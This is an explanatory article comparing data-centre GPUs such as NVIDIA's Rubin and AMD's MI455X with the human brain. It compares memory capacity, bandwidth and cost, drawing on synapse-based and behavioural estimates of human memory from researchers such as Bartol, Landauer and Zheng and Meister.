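# How a Data-Centre GPU Compares with a Human in Memory, Communication Speed and Hourly Cost

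## What is being compared: one GPU and one person

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of processor on which most companies train and run their AI models. The name comes from its original purpose, which was to draw images on screens. Writers on AI often compare one GPU with one person by how much information each holds, how fast each passes information on, and how much each costs per hour. A GPU holds tens to hundreds of gigabytes, moves terabytes every second and rents for a few dollars an hour. A person stores information in the brain, speaks two or three words a second and works for a wage.

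Those figures mean little unless we know what they count. The gigabytes refer to one of several kinds of memory that a GPU can reach. The terabytes per second usually describe traffic between the processor and its own memory, so comparing them with human speech compares a GPU's internal traffic with a person's external communication. The hourly price depends on the GPU model, the length of the contract and the month. Humans have no specification sheet, so researchers have to estimate how much a brain holds, and they get very different answers depending on whether they count its parts or test people's memory.

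### Bits, bytes and entropy

A bit is a 0 or a 1, which can record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 values, enough for one letter of plain English text. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes. Makers usually state memory in bytes but often state the speed of network links in bits, and confusing the two makes a figure wrong by a factor of eight.

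Capacity is the number of bits that a device can hold at once. It sets a ceiling on information and does not measure how much is there. A string of one million zeros takes up a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, yet the first few words of this sentence describe it completely. The mathematician Claude Shannon supplied the missing measure in 1948. Entropy is the average unpredictability of a message: if the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

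H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin yields exactly 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 yields only 0.08 bits, because the result is hardly ever news. Write down a hundred tosses of that biased coin as a row of 0s and 1s, and the record fills 100 bits of capacity while carrying about 8 bits of information. The gap is wide for people, since speech and text are highly predictable. A telephone line may carry tens of thousands of bits per second, but its information rate, the entropy that gets across once the predictable content and the noise are gone, is far lower.

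Bandwidth is the amount of data that can cross a boundary per second. Latency is the delay before the first data arrives. A parcel of memory cards sent by post has far more bandwidth than a phone call, but it takes two days to arrive, while the call has almost no delay. A GPU has several boundaries that data can cross, so a bandwidth figure for it is ambiguous unless the boundary is named.

### Inside the package

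A data-centre GPU is a package of many chips, though people call it a chip. NVIDIA, the largest maker, builds its current GPU, Rubin, around two compute dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as chip-making equipment can print. A fast link joins them into one processor with 336 billion transistors. NVIDIA's rival AMD uses eight smaller compute dies in the MI455X. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor on the same package, in stacks of up to twelve memory dies, and holds the numbers of a running AI model.

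The bandwidth of this memory is the number of data lines multiplied by the speed of each line. In the current generation, HBM4, each stack has 2,048 data lines. The MI455X has twelve stacks, and TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) puts the speed of each line at about 7.6 gigabits per second. Multiplying these gives about 187,000 gigabits per second, and dividing by eight gives the 23.3 TB/s that AMD advertises. Each stack holds 36 GB, for a total of 432 GB. NVIDIA fits eight stacks to a Rubin, so it has to drive each line faster to match that bandwidth, which proved harder than using more stacks.

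A GPU exchanges data more slowly with anything outside its package. According to NVIDIA's current figures, a Rubin GPU exchanges 19.2 TB/s with its own HBM and 3 TB/s with other GPUs in the same rack, over a proprietary connection called NVLink. It exchanges 0.45 TB/s with the network that leads to other racks, about a fortieth of the rate to its own memory. A separate link connects it to a CPU, the general-purpose processor that manages the machine.

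A data-centre GPU works as part of a larger system, and in some cases customers cannot use one by itself. NVIDIA offers the H100, which was widely used in 2023 and 2024, in servers of four or eight. Its Rubin racks hold 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. AMD designed the MI455X solely for its own 72-GPU rack, Helios. "One GPU" is therefore a unit of accounting. Figures per GPU are meaningful, but they include a share of the hardware that the GPUs have in common.

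The CPUs in a Rubin rack can carry up to 54 TB of ordinary, slower memory. That is 750 GB per GPU, well over twice the GPU's own HBM. GPU comparisons usually count only HBM because fetching data from CPU memory or disk greatly increases latency and reduces bandwidth, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The matching convention for a person is to measure an adult without a notebook or phone.

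### Parameters, tokens and batches

The HBM mostly holds a model, which consists of parameters, also called weights, whose values are set during training. Each parameter takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format and half a byte in a 4-bit format, so the same memory can hold four times as many 4-bit parameters, though they are less precise. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words and average about four characters in English.

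To produce one token, the processor has to read the weights it needs from HBM and do arithmetic with them. Many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, while older, dense models use all of them. If a dense model occupies 100 GB on a GPU with 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, reading the weights once takes 5.2 milliseconds. This limits a single conversation to about 190 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is.

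Serving one conversation at a time would be a poor use of the GPU, so operators group requests into a batch. The GPU reads the weights once and applies them to every conversation in the batch. With fifty conversations, the same 5.2 milliseconds produce fifty tokens, or about 9,600 per second in total, though each user still sees no more than 190 per second. Both rates are upper limits because they leave out the time for arithmetic and for reading the KV cache, the working data that the model keeps for each conversation. The closest a person can come to batching is giving a lecture, where everyone hears the same words. How fast a GPU "talks" therefore depends on whether we count one conversation or the whole batch.

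### What the makers publish

This table lists the manufacturers' figures for five GPUs, from the H100 of 2022 to the two main models of late 2026, except for the last two entries in the power column, which come from other sources.

| GPU | Maker | Memory (HBM) | Memory bandwidth | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, both directions added | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | NVIDIA | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 700 W |
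| B200 (Blackwell) | NVIDIA | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | NVIDIA | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Rubin | NVIDIA | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 3 TB/s | about 2,300 W (press report) |
| MI455X | AMD | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | undisclosed; probably above 2,000 W |

The chip-to-chip column lists the combined speed of sending and receiving, so each figure is twice the speed at which that GPU can send. An AMD MI455X, for example, has 36 links, and each carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction. That makes 14,400 gigabits, or 1.8 TB, per second going out and the same coming in, which AMD adds together to get 3.6 TB/s. NVIDIA also adds the two directions, so a Rubin GPU can send 1.5 TB/s, half its listed figure. Nobody adds a person's talking and listening speeds together, so a fair comparison should halve the GPU's figure first.

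The Rubin row uses specifications that NVIDIA lowered in September 2026. NVIDIA had previously advertised 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s over NVLink. Between 1 and 11 September, according to TechRadar's report on archived copies of the product page, it changed these to 19.2 and 3 TB/s without an announcement, cuts of about 13 and 17 per cent. The German hardware site Hardwareluxx, in *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*, attributes the NVLink cut mainly to difficulty keeping the signal clean at the planned frequency. The old figures still appear in some places, including NVIDIA's July technical article on Rubin. The lower figures are the safer choice because NVIDIA published them just as volume shipments were due to begin. Observer (2026) has since reported nearly $20 billion of Rubin sales in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

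Even the memory capacity, which NVIDIA left at 288 GB, depends on which Rubin a customer gets. For its standard board of eight Rubin GPUs, NVIDIA now lists 2 TB of HBM, down from 2.3 TB, and 130 TB/s of memory bandwidth, or about 250 GB and 16 TB/s per GPU. It has not explained the lower capacity. TechRadar raises the possibility that each GPU on the board has one of its eight memory stacks switched off, which roughly fits, since seven stacks of 36 GB make 252 GB. Earlier boards also have less memory per GPU than the chip's maximum, though the gap is smaller. NVIDIA lists 2.1 TB for eight B300s and 1.4 TB for eight B200s, or roughly 260 GB and 175 GB each.

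The power figures are the least certain in the table. The 2,300 watts for Rubin come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which reported them together with a memory bandwidth of 22.2 TB/s. NVIDIA has since abandoned that bandwidth, and the power rating may have changed as well. AMD has published no figure for the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates more than 2 kilowatts from the rack's consumption. Rack power is a better guide to what one GPU draws in practice, because it includes the GPU's share of CPUs and switches. NVIDIA uses 227 kilowatts as the planning figure for a Rubin rack at its highest power setting, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* gives 225 to 245 kilowatts for AMD's rack, which is about the same per GPU.

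The ratios in this comparison depend on when the GPU was made. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA's memory capacity per GPU grew 3.6-fold and its memory bandwidth 5.7-fold. Epoch AI found that both had doubled only about every four years up to 2023. The person has not changed in the meantime, so a ratio calculated for an H100 is several times too small for a Rubin.

### Two ways to measure each side

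The figures in the table are all rated figures, meaning what the maker says the hardware can do at its best. A delivered figure is what a user gets while the hardware does useful work. Verda, a cloud company, ran a standard communication test on GPUs whose links NVIDIA rates at 900 GB/s in each direction and got an average of 837 GB/s, or 93 per cent of the rating. (The test software calculates this number from elapsed time rather than measuring traffic on the links directly, and for the largest transfers it came out at 919 GB/s, above the rating.) The gap is larger for computing speed. Epoch AI cited a range of 20 to 70 per cent of the rated peak for training AI models, depending on the model and how its owners spread it over many chips. NVIDIA's engineers say that when a model is writing text, the memory bandwidth it achieves matters more than the peak on the specification sheet.

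For a person, the corresponding split is between structural and behavioural estimates. A structural estimate multiplies the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, by the number of bits each could store. For a behavioural estimate, researchers show volunteers a long series of pictures, test later how many they recognise, and calculate how many bits a memory would need to score that well. The two methods are supposed to measure the same quantity, but their answers differ by many orders of magnitude.

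As a rule of thumb, structural estimates correspond to rated figures, since both describe what the equipment could hold or send, and behavioural estimates correspond to delivered figures, since both describe what comes out in use. But a rated figure is much firmer than a structural estimate. An engineer can fill 288 GB of HBM with data and read every bit back. Nobody can do that with a synapse, so a structural estimate is only as good as the theory of memory behind it. Behavioural estimates miss whatever was not tested, and people surely know things that no experimenter has thought to ask about.

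The large errors come from comparing internal traffic with external communication. A GPU's 19.2 TB/s is a rated figure for traffic inside the package, most of it the same weights being read repeatedly, while the information rate of human speech is a behavioural figure for new information that reaches another person. Dividing the first by the second gives a number in the trillions. The GPU's internal traffic should instead be compared with the brain's, counted from its synapses, and human speech with the text that a GPU actually sends to its users.

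## How much the brain could store, counted from its synapses

At a synapse, a tiny gap separates the output fibre (axon) of one nerve cell (neuron) from a branch (dendrite) of another. When an electrical pulse, or spike, reaches the end of the axon, the axon may release a chemical that crosses the gap and makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Many synapses sit on small knobs on the dendrite called spines, and a stronger synapse usually has a bigger spine head. Capacity estimates depend on that link because an electron microscope can show the size of a spine in dead tissue but not the strength of its synapse.

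The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in the 1940s that learning changes these strengths and that the resulting pattern is the memory. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* lists the experiments that did most to support the idea. Synapses in the sea slug *Aplysia* changed after the animal formed a memory. Certain patterns of stimulation left synapses stronger for a long time, an effect called long-term potentiation. Teaching rodents to fear a sound had the same effect on neurons in the amygdala. These results show that synapses change when animals learn, but they do not quite prove that the changes are the memory, and some researchers doubt that they are.

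Structural estimates multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold. They assume, following Hebb, that the brain stores memories by changing the strengths of its synapses. A synapse with N distinguishable strengths can hold at most log₂ N bits.

### Counting the synapses

Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so researchers estimate the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though cortical counts vary between individuals by 100 per cent or more. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) uses 7,000 synapses per neuron, which gives a total of about 6 × 10¹⁴. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves this kind of product because each synapse connects two neurons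 and would otherwise be counted twice. The halving is correct only if the 7,000 includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes, in which case the total is about 3 × 10¹⁴.

We can check the number of synapses using their density. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, so a cortex of 500 cubic centimetres, a typical volume, would have 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex alone. The research project AI Impacts (2015) puts the whole brain at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, and *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) gives the textbook range as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Capacity estimates usually take 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, the bottom of that range, but the true count is probably two or three times higher.

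### How many strengths a synapse can have

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) estimates how finely the brain sets the size of a synapse by comparing pairs of synapses with the same history of signals. Such pairs occur naturally when one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both have the same sender and receiver. The researchers treated any difference in size within a pair as noise, which determines how many sizes are meaningfully different.

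The measurements came mainly from a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres, reconstructed in three dimensions from electron-microscope images of thin slices. The block contained 449 synapses, including 287 on spines that lay wholly inside it. It yielded ten usable pairs of synapses that shared both an axon and a dendrite, and two other rats yielded seven more. The pairs matched closely, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083, against 0.39 for 127 pairs that shared an axon but not a dendrite. Seventeen pairs drawn at random from the block would match that well about once in 5,000 tries.

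The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To see how many sizes fit into that range, the team spaced neighbouring sizes just far enough apart for an ideal observer to tell which is which 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in perception research. Each size is then about 17 per cent larger than the one below:

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The factor 1.015 comes from the 69 per cent threshold. With 26 sizes, each synapse can hold log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold has little effect on the estimate.

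Such precision is surprising because synapses fail to respond to many of the spikes that reach them. A synapse that responds to one spike in ten must receive about 1,300 spikes before the randomness in its average response falls to 8.3 per cent, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. So a single spike cannot convey the 4.7 bits to the receiving cell, even though an anatomist can recover them by measuring the spine.

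The 60-fold range was a weak point because it depends on the two most extreme spines. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same block, with 288 spines and the ten pairs. They sorted the spine heads by volume and started a new bin whenever the next head differed from the smallest in the current bin by more than the typical difference within a pair. This gave 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. From the number of spines in each bin, they calculated a Shannon entropy of 4.1 bits. An even spread across the bins would have given log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Adding one unusually large spine from an older data set raised their count from 24 to 25, but raised the count from the 2015 method to 39.

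Samavat and colleagues found a median variation of 0.12 instead of 0.083. The difference probably comes mostly from how they calculate a standard deviation, not from a disagreement about the noise. They divide by N − 1, which for a pair makes the result 1.41 times larger than dividing by N, enough to turn 0.083 into 0.117.

Both results describe one layer of CA1, a region of the rat hippocampus. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected spine measurements from several mammals, including some from human cortex, and got only 2 to 3 bits from spine volume and area. Their result depends on the smallest change in size they treat as meaningful, which they based on molecular fluctuations instead of matched pairs.

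Evidence from the mouse visual cortex is harder to reconcile with 4.7 bits. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, examined 160 connections in which one neuron made two synapses on another. The spines fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. Both spines of a pair usually belonged to the same group, but within a group their exact sizes were unrelated. If only what a pair has in common counts as stored information, as in the rat studies, these synapses hold at most one bit each. The comparison is imperfect because the rat pairs lay within a few micrometres of each other, while half the mouse pairs were more than 46 micrometres apart, so local signals could have adjusted each mouse synapse separately. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention that possibility but consider random fluctuation more likely. They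 also point out that paired synapses in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, lack the correlation found in CA1.

### From bits to terabytes

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each, rounded up from 4.7, to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is 62.5 TB, about 217 times the HBM of a Rubin GPU. They give the total as roughly 50 TB, and Cook (2026) repeats that figure in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. The rounding is acceptable because 4.1 bits per synapse would give 51 TB.

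An older estimate is 10 to 100 TB. The Dish's *The Human Mind's Raw Capacity* (2012) quotes the paragraph behind it, which AI Impacts attributes to the writer Forrest Wickman. In that paragraph, 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each give 10¹⁴ synapses, which store 100 TB at one byte each. A full byte would require 256 distinguishable strengths, ten times as many as anyone found in the rat. The paragraph does not explain the 10 TB figure, but 0.8 bits per synapse would produce it. AI Impacts noticed that its own synapse count implied 180 to 320 TB at one byte per synapse, but kept 10 to 100 TB because it understood this to be the common view among computational neuroscientists.

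| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.8 | 10 TB | Worked backwards from the total |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 12.5 TB | Two sizes only, as in Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| 10¹⁴ | 5 | 62.5 TB | Zheng and Meister, before rounding |
| 10¹⁴ | 8 | 100 TB | One byte per synapse |
| 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 350 TB | *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* |
| 10¹⁵ | 4.7 | 590 TB | Top of the textbook range |
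| 10¹⁵ | 20 | 2,500 TB | Worked backwards from 2.5 petabytes |

The popular figure of 2.5 petabytes, or 2,500 TB, has no comparable calculation behind it. It comes from a magazine column, Reber and Smith's *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?*, in which the psychologist Paul Reber answers a reader's question. Reber gives the brain one billion neurons, rather than 86 billion, with 1,000 connections each, and says that neurons combine in ways that raise capacity "exponentially", to around 2.5 petabytes. Each connection would then have to store 20,000 bits. Even with 10¹⁵ synapses, each would need to store 20 bits, which requires about a million distinguishable strengths. Combinations do not justify the figure, because although the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of synapses, capacity in bits is the logarithm of the number of patterns and so grows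 only in proportion to the number of synapses.

The press release for the 2015 study, the Salk Institute's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* (2016), contains a similar mistake. The tenfold increase was in the number of synapse sizes. The release gives the earlier assumption as one to two bits per synapse, so 4.7 bits is 2.4 to 4.7 times as much. Its total of "at least a petabyte" would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, which is above the textbook range.

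### An upper bound on what?

Bartol and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what a synapse can store, because more accurate measurement might reveal finer distinctions. Zheng and Meister call their total for the brain an upper bound and a "vast overestimate". The brain could reach that total only if every synapse could take any strength regardless of the others. Most combinations of strengths would not make a working brain, just as most settings of a language model's weights would not produce English.

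They tighten the bound by adding up the information that the genome and experience could supply. The genome has about 3 billion bases at 2 bits each, so it can supply at most 0.75 GB. Experience adds less than 4 GB if a person takes in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a century. The total is about 5 GB, a ten-thousandth of their 50 TB. The psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate from memory tests is lower still, at about a billion bits. The figure for experience depends entirely on the assumed rate, but even a rate a thousand times higher would add less than 4 TB.

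Redundancy also reduces the total. In the matched pairs, two synapses share an axon and a dendrite and reach the same size, so the second stores almost no additional information. Such doubling occurs about 10 per cent of the time in the hippocampus, according to the Salk Institute, so the direct loss is small. Overlap among synapses on different neurons could reduce the total far more, but comparing pairs cannot detect it.

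Synapses also store less than they could when most of them have the same strength. *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells* estimates that up to 85 per cent of some 35,000 synapses on a mouse's Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, are inactive or nearly so. By Shannon's formula, an 85-to-15 split between silent and active synapses gives 0.61 bits per synapse. Even if every active synapse stored another 4.7 bits, the average across all synapses would be only 1.3 bits.

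*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats log₂ N as a bound for an ideal observer who can inspect each synapse directly, whereas a brain can retrieve information from its synapses only through the firing of neurons. New memories also overwrite old ones when synapses have few strengths. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that beyond a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the number real neurons have, the capacity of two-strength synapses grows only as the square root of their number, so four times as many synapses store twice the information.

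*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reports synergy in a model network, meaning that the synapses together carry more information about the stored data than the sum of what each carries alone. Synergy cannot raise the upper limit on storage, because the joint entropy of many synapses never exceeds the sum of their separate entropies.

The strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses could therefore record at most 62.5 TB at the precision measured in rats. The brain's total memory could be larger, since the brain may have more synapses than that and may store information in other ways.

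### Storage outside synaptic strengths

The brain can also store information in where its synapses form, because it grows new ones and loses old ones. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* limits this information to the logarithm of the number of possible targets. A synapse that could have formed in any of 1,000 places would store up to about 10 bits by its location, twice what it stores by its strength.

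Another proposal concerns astrocytes, non-neuronal cells whose thin extensions touch many synapses. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023) built a mathematical model that stores memories in the coefficients that govern calcium flow through an astrocyte. In the later journal version, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, a network of N neurons has about N² synapses and N² astrocyte extensions and can store on the order of N³ memories. Doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the number of components but allows eight times as many memories. In an earlier design that used only neurons, the number of memories per component stayed constant as the network grew.

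That count of parts leaves out the calcium coefficients. If every process can exchange calcium with every other, there are about N⁴ coefficients, and N³ memories of N bits each also come to N⁴ bits. The extra capacity comes from these additional adjustable numbers, and it exists only if real astrocytes can set them through learning. The review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* describes experiments by Williamson and colleagues in which groups of astrocytes linked to learning became active again during recall. This suggests that astrocytes take part in memory, but it doesn't show how many distinguishable states they have, which is needed to calculate their capacity in bits.

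Cook collects objections to the idea that synapses store memories. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still remember it after metamorphosis, which breaks down the relevant synapses. Cook suggests that patterns of gene activity in the neuron's nucleus hold long-term memories instead, but presents a central part of the mechanism as speculation. If Cook is right, a structural estimate of the brain's storage would have to start from the states of the nucleus rather than a count of synapses.

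## How much people demonstrably remember

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates, from what people can show they have retained, that a normal adult remembers about a billion bits, or 0.125 GB. That is 1/500,000 of the 62.5 TB that 10¹⁴ synapses could record. A Rubin GPU has 1/217 of the memory in the synapse estimate but 2,300 times the memory in Landauer's, so the choice of estimate determines whether the person or the GPU has more memory.

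### Memory as a telephone line

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, treated memory as a communication line that carries information from the past to the future. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. People read a page or look at a picture, then take a test minutes or days later. Shannon's information theory is used to calculate how many bits they remembered, and dividing that number by the study time gives a rate in bits per second.

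Landauer reanalysed experiments, some of them his own, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Many of the tests were true/false or multiple choice, because even a faint memory raises the score on such questions. Good guesses also raise the score, so many of the experimenters gave the same test to a second group who had not seen or heard the material, and Landauer counted only the difference between the groups as memory.

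Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, gives the numbers for reading. People had to fill in words missing from a passage. Those new to the passage got 48 per cent right, and those who had earlier read it in full got 63 per cent. Landauer took the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(0.63 / 0.48) ≈ 0.4 bits per word

Reading about three words a second, people retained 1.2 bits per second. The rate was 2.3 bits per second for pictures and between 1 and 3 for the other materials, so most accounts of the work quote a single rate of 2.

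A person who is awake 16 hours a day for 70 years is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds. With no forgetting, 2 bits per second would add up to 3 billion bits. Landauer estimated that people lose a billionth of what they hold every second, though he was uneasy about how crude that figure was. If someone learns r bits per second and loses a fraction λ of the store per second, then after T seconds the store holds

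M = (r / λ)(1 − e^(−λT))

With r = 2, λ = 10⁻⁹ and T = 1.5 billion, M is about 1.5 billion bits, half the total without forgetting. On these assumptions the store could not exceed r/λ, or 2 billion bits, however long the person lived. Real forgetting is fast at first and then slows, so a constant rate is certainly wrong. The error hardly matters at this level of precision, because assuming no forgetting would only double the answer.

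Landauer also made estimates by other methods. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one that used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each word. They report that all his estimates came out at the same order of magnitude. The sounds of 40,000 words, at 50 bits each, come to only 2 million bits, so nearly all of a billion bits would have to be other kinds of knowledge.

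### How firm is the billion?

Smith thinks Landauer's memory estimate is about ten times too low, because the share of words people guess correctly is a poor measure of entropy. Suppose readers find half the words in a text obvious, while each of the others could equally well be any of 64 words. They would guess about half the words correctly, from which Landauer would infer 1 bit per word, but the true figure would be 3 bits. A better method is to have people bet money on each next letter. Such experiments gave an entropy for English about seven times as high as Landauer's, and Smith scales the memory estimate up to 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.25 GB. The objection to Landauer's formula is sound, but the factor of ten is a rough guess, and Smith calls for someone to redo the experiments properly.

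Landauer's paper also drew a reply in the same journal, *Cognitive Science*. Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) opens, as Smith quotes it, by calling the estimate "deeply flawed". Landauer responded with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The estimate is like the total size of the files on a disk, which does not show how much the disk can hold. That defence is fair, but it also means that the billion bits does not set a limit on what people could learn.

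Some later writers overlook the distinction and also misstate the number. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* gives Landauer's estimate as 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, which is at least 10,000 times too high, and cites it as agreeing with a count of synapses. The correct figure does not agree with that count.

If ordinary people remembered far less than humans can, people with exceptional memories should remember much more. Rajan Mahadevan memorised 31,811 digits of π, or about 106,000 bits (13 kilobytes) at 3.32 bits per digit. Smith puts Mahadevan's speed at memorising tables of random digits at 0.6 to 2.2 bits per second. This does not exceed the 1 to 3 bits per second that Landauer found for ordinary people, although verbatim recall is much harder than recognition.

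One reported case is far outside this range. A woman known as Elizabeth could apparently look at a pattern of random dots with one eye and, hours or days later, combine it with a second pattern shown to the other eye to see a three-dimensional shape. The largest patterns had a million dots. Smith calculates that if she could store such an image every 15 minutes for 50 years, her memory would hold 10¹³ bits. But the hidden shapes were simple, and Smith concedes that 1 per cent of the dots might have been enough to see them. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because they know of no supporting results, although they think such a surprising claim should have prompted many follow-up experiments.

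### Ten thousand pictures

Picture experiments make human memory seem almost limitless. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. Most of the photographs were like competent holiday snaps. The students then saw 160 pairs, each with one old and one new picture, and marked the more familiar one. They got 83 per cent right.

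Someone who remembered nothing would still get half the pairs right, so every wrong guess implies a lucky one. Standing therefore counted the errors twice. With S pictures shown, T test pairs and E errors, the number retained is

M = S(T − 2E) / T = 10,000 × (160 − 2 × 27.2) / 160 = 6,600

Other groups each saw 1,000 items of one type and retained 770 if they were ordinary pictures, 880 if they were striking pictures (such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth) and 615 if they were words. Showing ten times as many striking pictures raised the number retained about 9.3 times. Standing extrapolated this trend to estimate that 731,400 of a million striking pictures would be retained, but nobody in the experiment saw more than 1,000 of them.

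The new picture in each pair usually looked nothing like the old one, so a viewer could succeed by storing a few words about each picture, as *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* points out. In 2008, Brady, Konkle, Alvarez and Oliva ran a harder test. They showed people 2,500 objects over five and a half hours and then paired each old picture with one of three kinds of new one. People scored 92 per cent when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They had therefore remembered a good deal of visual detail. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* examined the same question in children, who have had less practice at telling similar objects apart.

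To turn such scores into bits, Landauer assumed that memory gives each picture a random code, and that a new picture seems familiar if its code matches a stored one. The fewer possible codes there are, the more often this happens. A score of 92 per cent after 2,500 pictures requires about 14,000 possible codes, or 13.8 bits per picture, the figure Mollica and Piantadosi cite from the 2008 experiment. Over the five and a half hours, that averages 1.7 bits per second, close to Landauer's rate. The same calculation gives 14.6 bits per picture for Standing's students, or 18 kilobytes for all 10,000 photographs, which is less than one small image file.

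The random code is only an assumption, and it uses more bits than necessary. A Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set, could score 92 per cent with fewer than 4 bits per picture. On the other hand, the 13.8-bit figure comes from the easiest of the three comparisons, and telling an open cupboard from a closed one takes more detail. Recognition scores are compatible with either a few bits per picture or a few dozen, but they do not require the thousands that a photograph file contains.

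### Knowing a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an English speaker has to learn about the language itself. For each kind of knowledge, they subtracted the entropy that remains after learning from the entropy before it, when many possibilities are open. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| Kind of knowledge | Low (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High (bits) | Source of the best guess |
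|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 50 sounds at 15 bits |
| Sound of each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 10 bits per word |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 300 bits per word |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 2 bits per word |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | Choosing among possible sentence structures |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | |

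The best guess is about 1.5 megabytes, and 96 per cent of it is word meaning. The estimate for word meaning is also the least certain. The researchers treated a meaning as a region in an abstract space of 300 dimensions, and learning the word as narrowing down that region. They estimated from the distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings, that this takes 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension, and they used 1 for the best guess. For the low estimate, they assumed that a child already has 40,000 concepts and only has to match each to its word. There are 40,000! (40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on) ways to do that, so learning the right one takes 553,809 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

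In an experiment on word frequency, 251 people were each asked 190 times which of two words was more common, and they were right 76.6 per cent of the time. The researchers took this to mean that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which needs 2 bits.

Learning 12.5 million bits by age 18 requires about 1,900 bits a day, or 0.03 bits per waking second. That is a sixtieth of Landauer's rate, so the two estimates do not conflict. Language would make up a little over 1 per cent of Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, leaving the rest for people, places, events and other facts.

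### The most that a lifetime could supply

These estimates all depend on what experimenters thought to test. Zheng and Meister's limit of about 5 GB avoids that problem, because people cannot remember more from experience than they took in. Nearly 4 GB of that limit comes from taking in 10 bits per second for a century.

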